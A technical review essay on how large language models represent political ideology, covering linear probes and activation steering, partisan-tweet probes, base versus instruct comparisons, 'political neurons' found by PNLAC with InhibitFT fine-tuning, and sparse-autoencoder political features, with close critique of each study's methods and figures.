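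Some heads predicted ideology well but had little influence on the text. One head in layer 26 of Llama-2 predicted politicians' scores with a correlation of 0.840, among the ten best in the model. But when the researchers steered only heads in layers 22 to 32, the slant of the text didn't change (a correlation of −0.022). Steering heads in the first 21 layers gave a correlation of 0.540. The later layers contain information about ideology, but by that point the output may already be determined, or steering those heads may have too little effect on it.

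When α was above 30 or below −30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40 per cent of the answers coherent. Mistral, for instance, started repeating a phrase about not being able to work.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, found that a simpler steering method also reliably changed models' political positions in multiple languages. The method, a centre-of-mass intervention, takes its direction from average activations. The study tested transfer between languages, so it doesn't answer the question about topics.

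### Judging bias, voting and rewriting

If the direction represents a general political outlook, steering along it should also affect tasks other than writing opinions. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Tianyi Zhang, 2025) tested this with the same kind of probe in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. In one task, the models classified political statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 240 statements by imitating 40 legislators on six issues, including abortion, border control and military aid to Ukraine.

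Llama-2 labeled most statements conservative when steered left and most of them liberal when steered right. Zhang compares this to a shift in point of view, since a moderate statement looks conservative to someone far enough to the left. Alternatively, conservative writing may complain about liberal bias more often, so that steering right makes the word "liberal" more likely.

The other models were less consistent. Zhang reports the correlation between α and the average label. A negative correlation means that steering left produces more "conservative" labels. (The paper codes "conservative" as −2 and "liberal" as +2, which would give the opposite sign, so the calculation probably used the reverse coding.) For Llama-2 the correlation stayed between −0.72 and −0.99, however many heads he steered. For Qwen it was −0.99 with 32 heads but 0.35 with 16. For Llama-3.1 it was mostly positive, including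 0.94 with 64 heads, but it was −0.55 with 32.

Each of these correlations uses only seven averages, one for each setting of α. They measure how steadily the labels change, not by how much, so a tiny but steady change could give a correlation close to 1. The changes of sign are harder to dismiss, because if the probe had found one stable axis in Llama-3.1, adding more heads that represent it should strengthen the effect without reversing it.

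Simulated voting was much harder to steer. Zhang asked the models whether they would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump "as a liberal" or "as a conservative". The liberal voters chose Biden almost every time, even under rightward steering. Among the conservative voters, steering moved Llama-3.1's votes in the expected direction and hardly changed Qwen's, but steering Llama-2 to the right increased its votes for Biden. Zhang (2026), in a master's thesis also called *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, describes the shift in Llama-3.1 as modest and inconsistent across different numbers of heads.

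The thesis suggests that the persona in the prompt may fix the model's state before steering can change it. That seems likely for the liberal voters, since the prompt nearly gives the answer. But this explanation can't account for why rightward steering made conservative voters less loyal to Trump. Zhang suggests that safety training may redirect strongly conservative text toward a more conventional answer, or that how a model evaluates a candidate may depend on more than ideology. Neither of these explanations has been tested yet.

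In the third task, Llama-2 had to rewrite the statements to be politically neutral. Leftward steering added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender students. Rightward steering produced more conservative rewrites overall, but its version of that statement was incoherent. Zhang reports that leftward rewrites generally stayed fluent more often. The same value of α can therefore have a mild effect in one direction but damage the text in the other, and a weaker rightward effect may be due more to incoherent text than to left-wing views that are hard to shift.

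Zhang also tested a text-trained probe on images. In Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and pictures, the average probe score of a legislator's official portrait correlated at 0.54 with the legislator's DW-NOMINATE score. For images that members of Congress posted on Twitter, averaged by member, the correlation was 0.58. Zhang acknowledges that the model may have recognized some of the faces. It could also have picked up differences in gender, race or dress between the parties. If it did, the direction represents a kind of person as much as a set of opinions and would be hard to separate from a persona.

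### Partisan tweets

DW-NOMINATE measures how politicians vote, but a model's activations might be organized around how they talk. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained probes to predict the author's party from the residual stream at the last token of each tweet.

The results use AUC, the probability that a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14 and changed little after that. At layer 18, which Tam chose for steering, the cross-validated AUC was 0.935. When asked directly, the model named the right party for only 64.4 per cent of the tweets. AUC and accuracy aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the activations contain partisan information that the model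 doesn't fully use in its answer.

Tam reports no test that held whole topics, or all the tweets of some members, out of training. Such a test matters because politicians have habits unrelated to their views. Senator Rand Paul, for example, tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, and a probe trained on some of those tweets could label the rest Republican without any information about policy.

Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one gave an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. That may be right, but noise alone produces a similar gap in the two-coordinate example above. Tweets vary widely in subject and tone, and without matched pairs that variation remains in the difference of averages.

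The steering experiment added the probe direction at layer 18, scaled to 15 to 30 per cent of the activation's length, while the model completed 150 prompts. For the prompt "Medicare for All would", leftward steering produced praise for a more equitable system, and rightward steering produced "a nightmare for taxpayers". The rightward completion also attributed a quotation to a real Republican congressman, with figures that Tam describes as fabricated. On Obamacare, however, steering in either direction produced text that opposed repeal. The evidence is mainly examples, with no overall score for how often the steering worked.

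Some prompts had nothing to do with policy. When asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model mentioned Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Its answers about cars and home energy were similar in both directions. These results fit a persona at least as well as a left-right axis, because a taste in cities and a habit of quoting certain politicians are traits of a speaker.

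Tam also ablated the direction at one layer. The completion about Bernie Sanders became a plain biographical summary, but the one about Medicare for All still leaned right ("a step back for patient care") and some others still leaned left. Later layers may rebuild the political leaning from information stored elsewhere, or the model may represent partisanship along more than one direction, as Tam points out.

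### Before and after alignment training

Fine-tuning could move a model along a political direction only if that direction, or something close to it, already existed in the model. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base model, which Meta had trained on large amounts of text. The Instruct version had also gone through alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and answer as users prefer.

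Tam gave both models 84 prompts on political and other subjects and measured how far their layer-18 activations extended along the direction from the tweets. In the base model, the scores ran from −0.50 (the ACLU, a civil liberties group) to 1.25 (the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank). In the Instruct model, they ran only from −0.01 to 0.39. The Instruct model's text was also more neutral. The base model completed a prompt about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege", while the Instruct model's output described the subject as complex and listed arguments for and against.

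Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the output. Showing that the structure stays in place would require a probe trained on the base model, because the direction came from the Instruct model's activations and may mean something different in the base model. Formatting could also explain some of the Instruct model's narrower range. If its prompts ended with the usual chat markers, the last token was always the same, which alone would make the activations more alike.

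The idea of a complete disconnection also conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which steering the Instruct model produced partisan text. In the later experiment, the Instruct model stayed balanced when Tam steered it with single sparse features, but the two policy features moved the activations only about an eighth as far along the partisan direction as the full probe did. The Instruct model may need stronger steering. The type of prompt may also matter, since the model continued unfinished sentences in the first experiment and replied as a chat assistant in the second.

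A probe score can also mislead about which way a model leans. The Instruct model's average score was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080), yet its answers were balanced. Tam's sparse-feature analysis traces much of the offset to the tweet data and to a formal writing style. Kim and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their probes scored ordinary essays as slightly conservative in models whose unsteered statements GPT-4o rated as liberal. Zero on the probe's scale doesn't mean political neutrality, so comparisons between models or writing styles need a separate check of the text.

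### One axis or several

DW-NOMINATE and party labels both compress many opinions into a single score. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that this mixes up different political concepts. The French National Front, for instance, has a far-right reputation but has supported left-leaning economic policies. They wrote about 10,000 statements on 17 topics and divided them into four dimensions:

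| Dimension | Left-leaning concept | Right-leaning concept | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Jobs, taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | World affairs, immigration, foreign policy, politics |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Civil rights, voting, guns, abortion, free speech |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Technology, religion, education, culture, LGBTQ issues |

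In a plot of Llama-3-8B's activations at layer 20, right-leaning statements about markets mix with left-leaning statements about civil liberty. Both are calls for less state interference, but a single left-right axis puts them at opposite ends. The plot shows only two of several thousand dimensions, though, so the two groups may be well separated in others.

Hu and colleagues found a direction for each of the four dimensions in eight open models. They used three methods: subtracting averages, taking the main line of variation among the differences between matched statements, and training a linear probe. They report that the directions separate the four dimensions, steer the models' answers, and classify statements well, even ones unlike the training data. The classification result is evidence that the directions measure political content, but it doesn't show that a direction fitted on taxes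 would work on abortion.

Separate directions could still overlap enough to cause some coupling. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.2 between the economic and social directions, though small, would be far larger than expected by chance, and might cause a large change in economic opinions to shift social ones too.

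The four-dimensional picture also offers another explanation for the success of single-axis probes. Suppose a model has four perpendicular directions of length 1, u₁ to u₄, and uses each for one dimension only. Because American politicians tend to be on the same side on all four, a probe trained on their scores could find

w = (u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄)/2.

This combined direction would predict party very well. Steering by α along w would push the model by α/2 along each of the four directions, so its text on every issue would shift the same way. Kim and colleagues would have found much the same results on nine issues even if the model had no component shared by all the topics.

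### Testing the direction against coupling

Testing on entire held-out topics could distinguish a common axis from a sum of separate ones. The table shows what the main experiments used instead.

| Study | How the direction was found | New material in the test | Whole topics held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Politicians' names and voting scores | Other politicians, news outlets, foreign parties; steering on nine issues | No. The prompts name no topic, but the scores combine many |
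| Zhang | Politicians' names and voting scores | Judging, voting and rewriting | No, for the same reason |
| Tam | Tweets and the author's party | Other tweets; steering on 150 prompts | None reported |
| Hu and colleagues | Left and right statements, separately for each dimension | Statements unlike the training data | Each direction uses all the topics in its dimension |

Measuring a fine-tuned model with one of these probes wouldn't be enough to show whether its opinions had shifted in general or only on one topic. Suppose training on economics moves the model a distance s along only the economic direction u₁. Its score on the combined direction w still changes by s/2, because w includes u₁. This would look like a general shift to the right, even though the model's opinions on abortion and policing had stayed the same.

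A better test of mediation would be to fine-tune the model on economics and then ablate a direction found from economics statements alone, with a random direction as a control.

The behavioural evidence is evidence against the four directions being completely independent. Chen and colleagues moved GPT-3.5 to the right on guns, race and gender by training it on right-wing economics, which shouldn't happen if fine-tuning moves only an isolated economic direction. The directions may overlap, or fine-tuning may move several of them together because the training answers resemble what a particular kind of speaker would say. Steering with w can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because it is designed to move all the directions at once.

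## Neurons shared by all topics and neurons tied to one

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied what changes in a model's feed-forward neurons when training on one topic shifts its opinions on others, which steering experiments don't reveal. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, they propose that models have *general political neurons*, which influence stance on every political topic, and *topic-specific neurons*, which influence stance on only one. On this account, fine-tuning a model on race changes both kinds, and the change in the general neurons also shifts its answers on the economy.

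If this is right, restricting the general neurons during training should reduce the shift on other topics without affecting the trained topic. In the main experiment, restricting them reduced coupling by about a third, while restricting the same number of random neurons didn't reduce it. But the experiments don't establish that the general neurons are specifically political.

### How the method finds the neurons

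The study used four open models: Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B from Alibaba. For each of the six topics in IdeoINST, Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of each model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning answers.

They then looked for neurons that behave differently in the two copies, using a method called Political Neuron Localization through Activation Contrasting (PNLAC), which compares activations over a whole response. Many existing methods for finding important neurons trace the cause of one known output token. That doesn't work for open-ended political answers, because the same view can be expressed in many different words.

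Both copies process the same text, which consists of a question and a response. At every position where the model predicts a token of the response, PNLAC records the activation of each neuron. The score of neuron i on topic t is

dᵢ(t) = √( Σ (aᵢ,right − aᵢ,left)² / n ),

where aᵢ,right and aᵢ,left are the neuron's activations in the two copies, the sum runs over all response positions in all the texts, and n is the number of those positions. This is the root-mean-square difference between the two copies.

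For each topic, PNLAC keeps the neurons whose scores exceed a threshold γ. The paper gives γ as a percentage, and larger values select more neurons, so γ seems to be the share of neurons kept. The main experiments used 5 per cent. If Nₜ is the set of neurons kept for topic t, the general neurons are those in all six sets,

G = N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ N₃ ∩ N₄ ∩ N₅ ∩ N₆,

and the topic-specific neurons for topic t are the rest of that topic's set,

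Pₜ = Nₜ \ G.

Here is an example with invented scores, only three topics, and a rule that keeps every neuron scoring above 0.5:

| Neuron | Crime | Race | Science | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | General |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Specific to crime |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Specific to crime and specific to race |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | None |

The set for crime is {1, 2, 3}, the set for race is {1, 3} and the set for science is {1}. Only neuron 1 is in all three, so it is the only general neuron. Neuron 3 is in the sets for both crime and race, but it counts as "topic-specific" for each. With six topics, a neuron that five of them share would still count as topic-specific. The paper describes these neurons as unique to individual topics, but the formula doesn't ensure that. Some of them could carry opinion changes from one topic to another.

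### Nearly identical lists

General neurons made up about 4.35 per cent of all neurons in the four models, and topic-specific neurons about 0.65 per cent. These add up to 5 per cent, as expected if PNLAC keeps the top 5 per cent for each topic. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so it would have about 20,000 general neurons and about 3,000 topic-specific neurons per topic.

About 87 per cent of the neurons on any topic's list are on all six lists. If the lists were unrelated, only about one neuron in 64 million would be on all of them. The overlap therefore can't be a coincidence, but it may have little to do with politics.

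Some neurons may rank near the top for every topic because their activations are large. PNLAC measures the raw difference in a neuron's activation between the two copies of the model and doesn't divide it by the neuron's usual range. A neuron whose activations vary between −10 and 10 can easily differ by 1 between the copies, while one that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 can't, even if training has completely changed what it responds to. Some of the neurons with large activations may respond mainly to punctuation or common words.

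The squaring also removes the sign of each difference. Suppose a response has four tokens. Neuron A's activation is 0.4 higher in the right-wing copy at every token, so its score is 0.4. Neuron B's activation is 0.5 higher at two tokens and 0.5 lower at the other two, so its score is 0.5. PNLAC ranks B above A, although only A differs between the copies in a consistent direction. The general neurons may therefore include many that don't push the model consistently to either side. A neuron could also push rightward on guns and leftward on immigration and still count as general.

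*DPN-LE* (2026) looks for neurons for personality traits by comparing activations on texts that are high and low in a trait. It selects neurons partly by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values. Opposite differences cancel out in this score, so Neuron B would have a d of zero. The selection also depends on the size of the activations, so scale still affects it. The method sorts the selected neurons into mutually exclusive sets and intervenes on only 0.5 per cent of all neurons. Ranking the neurons of the political models by Cohen's d alone would show how much of the 87 per cent overlap remains once scale and sign are taken into account.

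### Copying the neurons into the original model

A large difference in activation doesn't prove that a neuron influences the model's answers, so Zhang and colleagues tested the two groups with activation patching. They recorded the activations of the chosen neurons in a copy trained on right-leaning answers, then inserted them into the original model while it wrote its own answers, leaving the other activations alone. If the labels are correct, patching the general neurons should move the original model to the right on every topic, and patching the topic-specific neurons for race should move it only on race.

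The test used 100 IdeoINST questions per topic. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer left-leaning (−1) or right-leaning (+1), and the average was the model's stance on the topic. Before any patching, the four models leaned left on almost every topic. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.78 on both race and the economy and −0.21 on science. The only right-leaning score was Llama-3.2-3B's +0.10 on crime.

Patching the general neurons moved the models to the right across topics. Patching the topic-specific neurons clearly shifted the models' stance on the matching topic and only slightly shifted their stance on the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the slight shift may be due to a small overlap between the topics. They also report that the findings transfer to two political questionnaires, the Political Compass and the IDRlabs Ideologies Test. Neither questionnaire gives separate scores by topic, so the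 questionnaires can test only the general shift.

This is better evidence than a probe could give, because changing the activations changed the answers. The contrast between the two groups is less informative, because the general group is almost seven times as large as the topic-specific one. Patching it should have a broader and stronger effect even if the two groups contained the same mix of neurons. The paper doesn't describe a comparison with randomly chosen groups of the same sizes, which would have shown how much of the effect is due to size.

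Patching also can't show where training changed the model, because a neuron's activation depends on the earlier layers. If fine-tuning changed only layer 5, neurons in layer 30 would still have different activations, and copying those activations into the original model could transfer the new opinions. The general neurons may therefore only pass on a change made in an earlier layer.

It is also unclear whether the right-wing copy supplied its activations while processing the original model's answer as it was generated, or while generating an answer of its own. In the second case, some of the transferred activations would represent the particular words the right-wing copy was about to generate. The patch could then make the original model repeat right-wing phrases without changing how it evaluates a policy.

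As in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the prompt told the models to express a political leaning. GPT-4o-mini then had to label every answer left or right, even a balanced one. A small change in wording can therefore move an answer's score from −1 to +1, and the reported shifts may overstate the change a user would notice.

### Restricting the general neurons during training

The most direct test of coupling is InhibitFT, a modified form of fine-tuning. It uses PNLAC to find the general neurons, then freezes their output weights while training the model on right-leaning answers about one topic. The other neurons remain trainable. As a control, Zhang and colleagues froze the output weights of randomly selected neurons instead.

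They measured coupling by how far the model's stance moved on the five topics it was not trained on. For a model trained on topic j,

RMSEⱼ = √( (1/5) Σ (Sₜ,trained − Sₜ,original)² ),

where Sₜ is the model's stance on topic t and the sum runs over every topic except j. A value of 0 means that no other topic moved. If every other topic moved by 0.6, the RMSE is 0.6. But it is also about 0.6 if one topic moved by 1.34 and the other four stayed still, and it is the same whether the movement was to the left or the right.

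These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the reduction relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Topic trained | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons restricted | Random neurons restricted | Reduction with general neurons restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.847 | 0.433 | 0.907 | 49% |
| Race | 0.517 | 0.278 | 0.717 | 46% |
| Economy | 0.682 | 0.439 | 0.717 | 36% |
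| Immigration | 0.679 | 0.479 | 0.691 | 29% |
| Gender | 0.499 | 0.396 | 0.514 | 21% |
| Science | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.577 | 8% |
| Mean | 0.629 | 0.422 | 0.687 | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20.6 per cent for this model. That number matches the absolute fall in the mean, from 0.629 to 0.422, or 0.207 points on the stance scale. The reduction is 33 per cent of the original coupling, so InhibitFT works better than reported, but about two-thirds of the coupling remains.

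The reported figures for the two Qwen models also match the absolute falls. The relative falls are 38 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 35 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. For Llama-3.2-3B, the reported 20.3 per cent matches neither the absolute fall (0.152) nor the relative fall (40 per cent).

Before training on crime, Llama-3.1-8B had an average stance of −0.55 on the other five topics. If the rightward shift were the same on all five, ordinary fine-tuning would move the average to about +0.30, which is right-leaning. InhibitFT would move it to about −0.12, which is slightly left of centre but still far from where it started.

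Science is the clearest exception. Restricting the general neurons hardly reduced the coupling from science training, which became the strongest of the six. If these neurons were the main route between topics, restricting them should reduce the coupling about equally whichever topic the model is trained on. Science training may affect the other topics by a different route. The right-leaning science answers in IdeoINST are mostly not very partisan, so the model may learn a distrust of experts from them, for example, rather than a political side.

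The pattern across topics varies between models, though. For science, the reduction was 40 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and 16 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B. For immigration, it was 9 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and 40 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

In the control for race, restricting random neurons raised coupling in Llama-3.1-8B from 0.517 to 0.717, a change as large as the average benefit of InhibitFT, which suggests that the noise can be large. With only 100 questions per topic, two measurements of the same model could also differ by up to about 0.1 by chance. Because the RMSE squares every difference, these chance changes don't cancel out, so the smallest coupling values, such as 0.152 for Llama-3.2-3B after race training, may be partly noise.

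Even so, choosing neurons by their PNLAC scores clearly matters, because the overall result is too consistent to be an accident. InhibitFT produced less coupling than both ordinary fine-tuning and the random control in all 24 comparisons (four models, six topics). In the other three models, restricting random neurons changed the average coupling by less than 0.01.

### Why so much coupling remains

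The remaining coupling may pass through the general neurons. InhibitFT freezes a neuron's output weights, the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, but training can still change the neuron's activation by changing its input weights or earlier layers.

If a general neuron's vector makes right-wing phrases more likely, InhibitFT leaves that vector unchanged, but the neuron can still activate more strongly and add more of the vector to the residual stream. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the coupling would remain if the general neurons' activations were fixed too. A more direct test would hold those activations at the original model's values while the retrained model answers.

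Part of the reduction could also be a side effect of slower learning. PNLAC selects the neurons whose activations differ most between the two retrained copies, so training may rely most on these neurons. Restricting them could make it harder for the model to learn the right-leaning answers, and a model that learns less would also shift less on other topics. Restricting random neurons is a poor control for this, because most of those neurons may matter little to training.

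Zhang and colleagues report that the model's opinions on the trained topic shifted as much with InhibitFT as with ordinary fine-tuning, which is evidence against this explanation. However, they show this result only in charts, and readers can't check it against the tables because the RMSE excludes the trained topic.

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* more directly checks a related method, which removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training. It compares the method with ablating random directions and with ordinary training on fewer examples, which tests whether less learning alone would have the same effect. The same test for InhibitFT would be to stop ordinary fine-tuning early, when coupling has fallen to 0.42, and see whether the trained topic has moved less than it does with InhibitFT.

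The paper also claims that InhibitFT preserves the general quality of the answers, based on two automatic scores, for grammar and for relevance to the question. On the IdeoINST questions, every trained model scored between about 0.03 and 0.05 for grammar and between about 0.04 and 0.11 for relevance. The paper describes higher scores as better but doesn't explain why these are so low. If they are shares of acceptable answers, nearly all the answers were ungrammatical, which is hard to believe. The tables also give no scores for the original models. The trained models' similar scores suggest that InhibitFT did no more damage than ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't show whether the models could still reason or recall facts as well as before.

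### Coupling returns when more neurons are restricted

Zhang and colleagues repeated InhibitFT with eight values of γ, from 2.5 to 25 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average coupling was 0.51 at 2.5 per cent and 0.42 at both 5 and 7.5 per cent. It then rose to 0.49 at 12.5 per cent and 0.58 at 25 per cent, close to the 0.63 of ordinary fine-tuning. At 25 per cent, coupling from training on gender or science was slightly higher than with no restriction.

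This is surprising because raising γ only adds neurons. Each topic's list at 25 per cent contains its whole list at 5 per cent, so the general neurons at 25 per cent include all the general neurons at 5 per cent. The neurons whose restriction reduced the coupling are still restricted when the coupling returns.

The paper's explanation is that PNLAC separates general from topic-specific neurons less precisely when γ is high. Longer lists for each topic overlap more, so neurons that mainly serve one topic end up in the general set. This could explain why restricting more neurons gives no further benefit, but it can't by itself explain why the earlier benefit disappears.

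With many topic-specific neurons also restricted, the model has fewer ways to learn the right-leaning answers on crime alone. Training may instead rely on input weights or on neurons outside the restricted set, and those changes may affect other topics too. This explanation fits the results, but it also means that coupling doesn't depend on changes to one fixed set of output weights, since training can produce nearly as much of it by changing other weights.

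Zhang and colleagues conclude from this experiment that the two kinds of political neurons together make up roughly 5 per cent of the model. But the experiment shows that InhibitFT works best at a setting of 5 to 7.5 per cent, not how many political neurons there are. At a setting of 5 per cent, the two groups for any topic add up to 5 per cent by construction. Zhang and colleagues chose this setting by comparing results on the same topics they used to measure coupling, so the main figures may slightly overstate how well InhibitFT works. The similar result at 7.5 per cent suggests that any overstatement is small.

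### Whether the general neurons are political

PNLAC compares left-wing and right-wing copies of a model trained on the same questions in the same format, so anything both copies learned about the format should largely cancel out. But the left-wing and right-wing answers can still differ in ways other than their politics.

One sample question from the crime topic is whether the justice system treats Black or white people less fairly. The left-leaning answer is a direct claim that it treats Black people less fairly, followed by reasons. The right-leaning answer is a guarded statement that unfair treatment may occur, but that people should avoid generalizing and judge each case on its evidence. If this difference in tone is common in the dataset, a neuron that responds to cautious phrasing could score highly on all six topics. Restricting that neuron might then reduce a change of tone that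 GPT-4o-mini had counted as a change of political stance.

A non-political comparison would help to rule this out. Researchers could train one copy of a model to give blunt answers about cooking and another to give guarded ones, then apply PNLAC to the pair. They could also compare two copies trained to prefer different hobbies. If most of the 20,000 general neurons in Llama-3.1-8B also ranked highest in these comparisons, calling them political would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues report no such control, so their results could reflect a left-right axis spread over many neurons, a persona, or a change of style.

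The study also used the same six topics to find the general neurons and to measure coupling. For example, when it tested whether training on crime still affected race, it restricted neurons chosen partly from models trained on race. A stricter test would find the general neurons from five topics and measure coupling on the sixth. The questionnaires don't make up for this, because the paper uses them to measure stance only in the patching experiment. For InhibitFT, it reports only text-quality scores on them.

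The patching and InhibitFT experiments also studied only rightward shifts, in models that mostly started on the left. The general neurons might help maintain a model's default position, in which case disturbing them in any way would make right-wing answers more likely. Patching in activations from a left-wing copy could test this, preferably on questions where the original model is near the centre. If the neurons represent a general political lean, the answers should move left.

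The location of the neurons is also uncertain. The 2025 version places most of them in the topmost layers. The later version, published under the same title at the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, places them in "the middle and later layers" (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract keeps the claims that the reduction is 20 per cent and that only 5 per cent of neurons are enough.

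Neurons in the top layers are close to the output and may mainly select words after earlier layers have determined the answer's argument. When Kim and colleagues steered only the later attention heads of Llama-2, the political slant of its text didn't change. Neurons in the middle layers are better placed to affect the argument itself. Activations often grow larger in later layers, which would raise neurons' scores there because PNLAC doesn't correct for scale. Dividing each score by the neuron's usual activation range would show whether the political neurons really cluster in the later layers.

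## Sparse features that carry political content

A single neuron often represents several unrelated concepts, so a neuron could appear on all six topic lists that Zhang and colleagues compiled without representing anything the topics share. When researchers separate these concepts with sparse autoencoders, the political features they find look more like particular subjects and talking points than a general political lean. But the method could produce that result even in a model that has one.

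### From mixed neurons to sparse features

Neurons mix meanings because the network packs its many properties into overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent three subjects. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

guns = (1, 0), taxes = (−0.5, 0.87), abortion = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron now responds to all three subjects, but the layer as a whole still distinguishes them. For a text about guns, h = (1, 0), and its products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves only guns. For a text about guns and taxes, h = (0.5, 0.87), the products are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same rule leaves guns and taxes, each at half strength. If all three subjects are present, the vectors add up to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works as long as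 only a few properties are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the original directions. Its encoder computes a score for each of m features, where m is much larger than the number of entries in h:

a = W(h − b) + c.

A sparsity step then sets most of the scores to zero. In the TopK version,

zᵢ = max(aᵢ, 0) if aᵢ is among the k largest scores, and 0 otherwise.

The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from what remains:

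h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to reduce the squared error between h and the rebuilt vector. An older version keeps every positive score but adds the penalty λΣzᵢ to the error. To ablate feature i, researchers replace h with h − zᵢdᵢ, which leaves the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged.

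Features come without names. Researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them most, or have a language model do so.

### What a general-purpose feature would have to do

A general-purpose feature for opinions would be active on many topics, and it would track stance, not subject matter. For each topic t, one could compute

Dᵢ(t) = (average zᵢ on right-leaning statements) − (average zᵢ on left-leaning statements).

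A feature that tracks stance should have a Dᵢ(t) that is clearly nonzero and has the same sign on every topic. A feature for guns would have a value near zero, because it is active on both sides of the gun debate. Ablating a general stance feature should also shift the model's answers on topics that weren't used to find it. If it doesn't, the feature may only reflect a political lean that other parts of the network produce.

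### Counting political features in two models

*Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) compares two chat models of similar size, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. It defines a model as ideologically deep if it has many political features and can answer from either side without refusing. When told to answer as a conservative, Llama often refused, while Gemma mostly complied. Under steering, Gemma's probability of a liberal answer ranged from 45 to nearly 100 per cent, but Llama's ranged only from 80 to 96 per cent.

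To explain this difference, they used two public families of sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, with about 131,000 features for each model. On 126 political statements, Gemma had on average 7.3 times as many active features per statement as Llama. In their abstract, Kabir and colleagues call these "political features", but the count includes every feature that responded to any part of a statement, even its grammar. Other counts from the same study give smaller ratios:

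| Count | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different features active on the 126 statements | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Features more strongly active on liberal answers | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |
| Features more often active on liberal answers | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |

The ratio also depends on the autoencoders. A TopK autoencoder allows a fixed number of active features per token, regardless of how much the model has learned about politics. Llama Scope uses TopK training, while Gemma Scope keeps every feature above a learned threshold. The Llama autoencoder was also trained on the base model, but the experiment used the chat model.

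In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted features that respond to a single word and its variants. Such features were 46 times as common in Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-9B as in Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama can tell words apart, so a gap that large probably has more to do with the autoencoders than with what the models have learned. The 7.3 figure could have the same cause.

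### What the labels and the ablation measured

Kabir and colleagues labelled features with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written explanations of features. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the features active on a statement and asked it to name the statement's topic. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4o-mini was correct in 149 of 212 cases for Gemma (70 per cent) and 13 of 20 for Llama (65 per cent). The paper reports strong results for Gemma and a near-total failure for Llama, but accuracy was similar for the two models, though Llama's features gave GPT-4o-mini far fewer cases to judge. The prompt also included the statement itself, with an instruction not to rely on it.

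Even perfect accuracy would only be evidence that the features track subject matter. A general-purpose stance feature would be useless for this task, because it would be active on every topic and so couldn't distinguish gun control from tax policy.

In the abstract of the first version, Kabir and colleagues claim that ablating a core political feature in the deep model led to "consistent, logical shifts in its reasoning across related topics", and that doing the same in the shallow model increased refusals. The main text of that version describes no such experiment. The revised version, from November 2025, reports an ablation of 71 features at once, only in Gemma, with refusals as the only outcome. Before the ablation, Gemma refused at most about 3 per cent of the questions on any topic. Afterwards it refused more on most topics, up to roughly 17 per cent.

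Kabir and colleagues interpret refusal as a sign that a model lacks the features it needs to answer. Removing 71 features might also damage the model in ways unrelated to politics, and they report no comparison with removing 71 random features. They also didn't measure whether the remaining answers moved left or right, so the experiment can't show that the features carry a shared stance, let alone that one core feature does.

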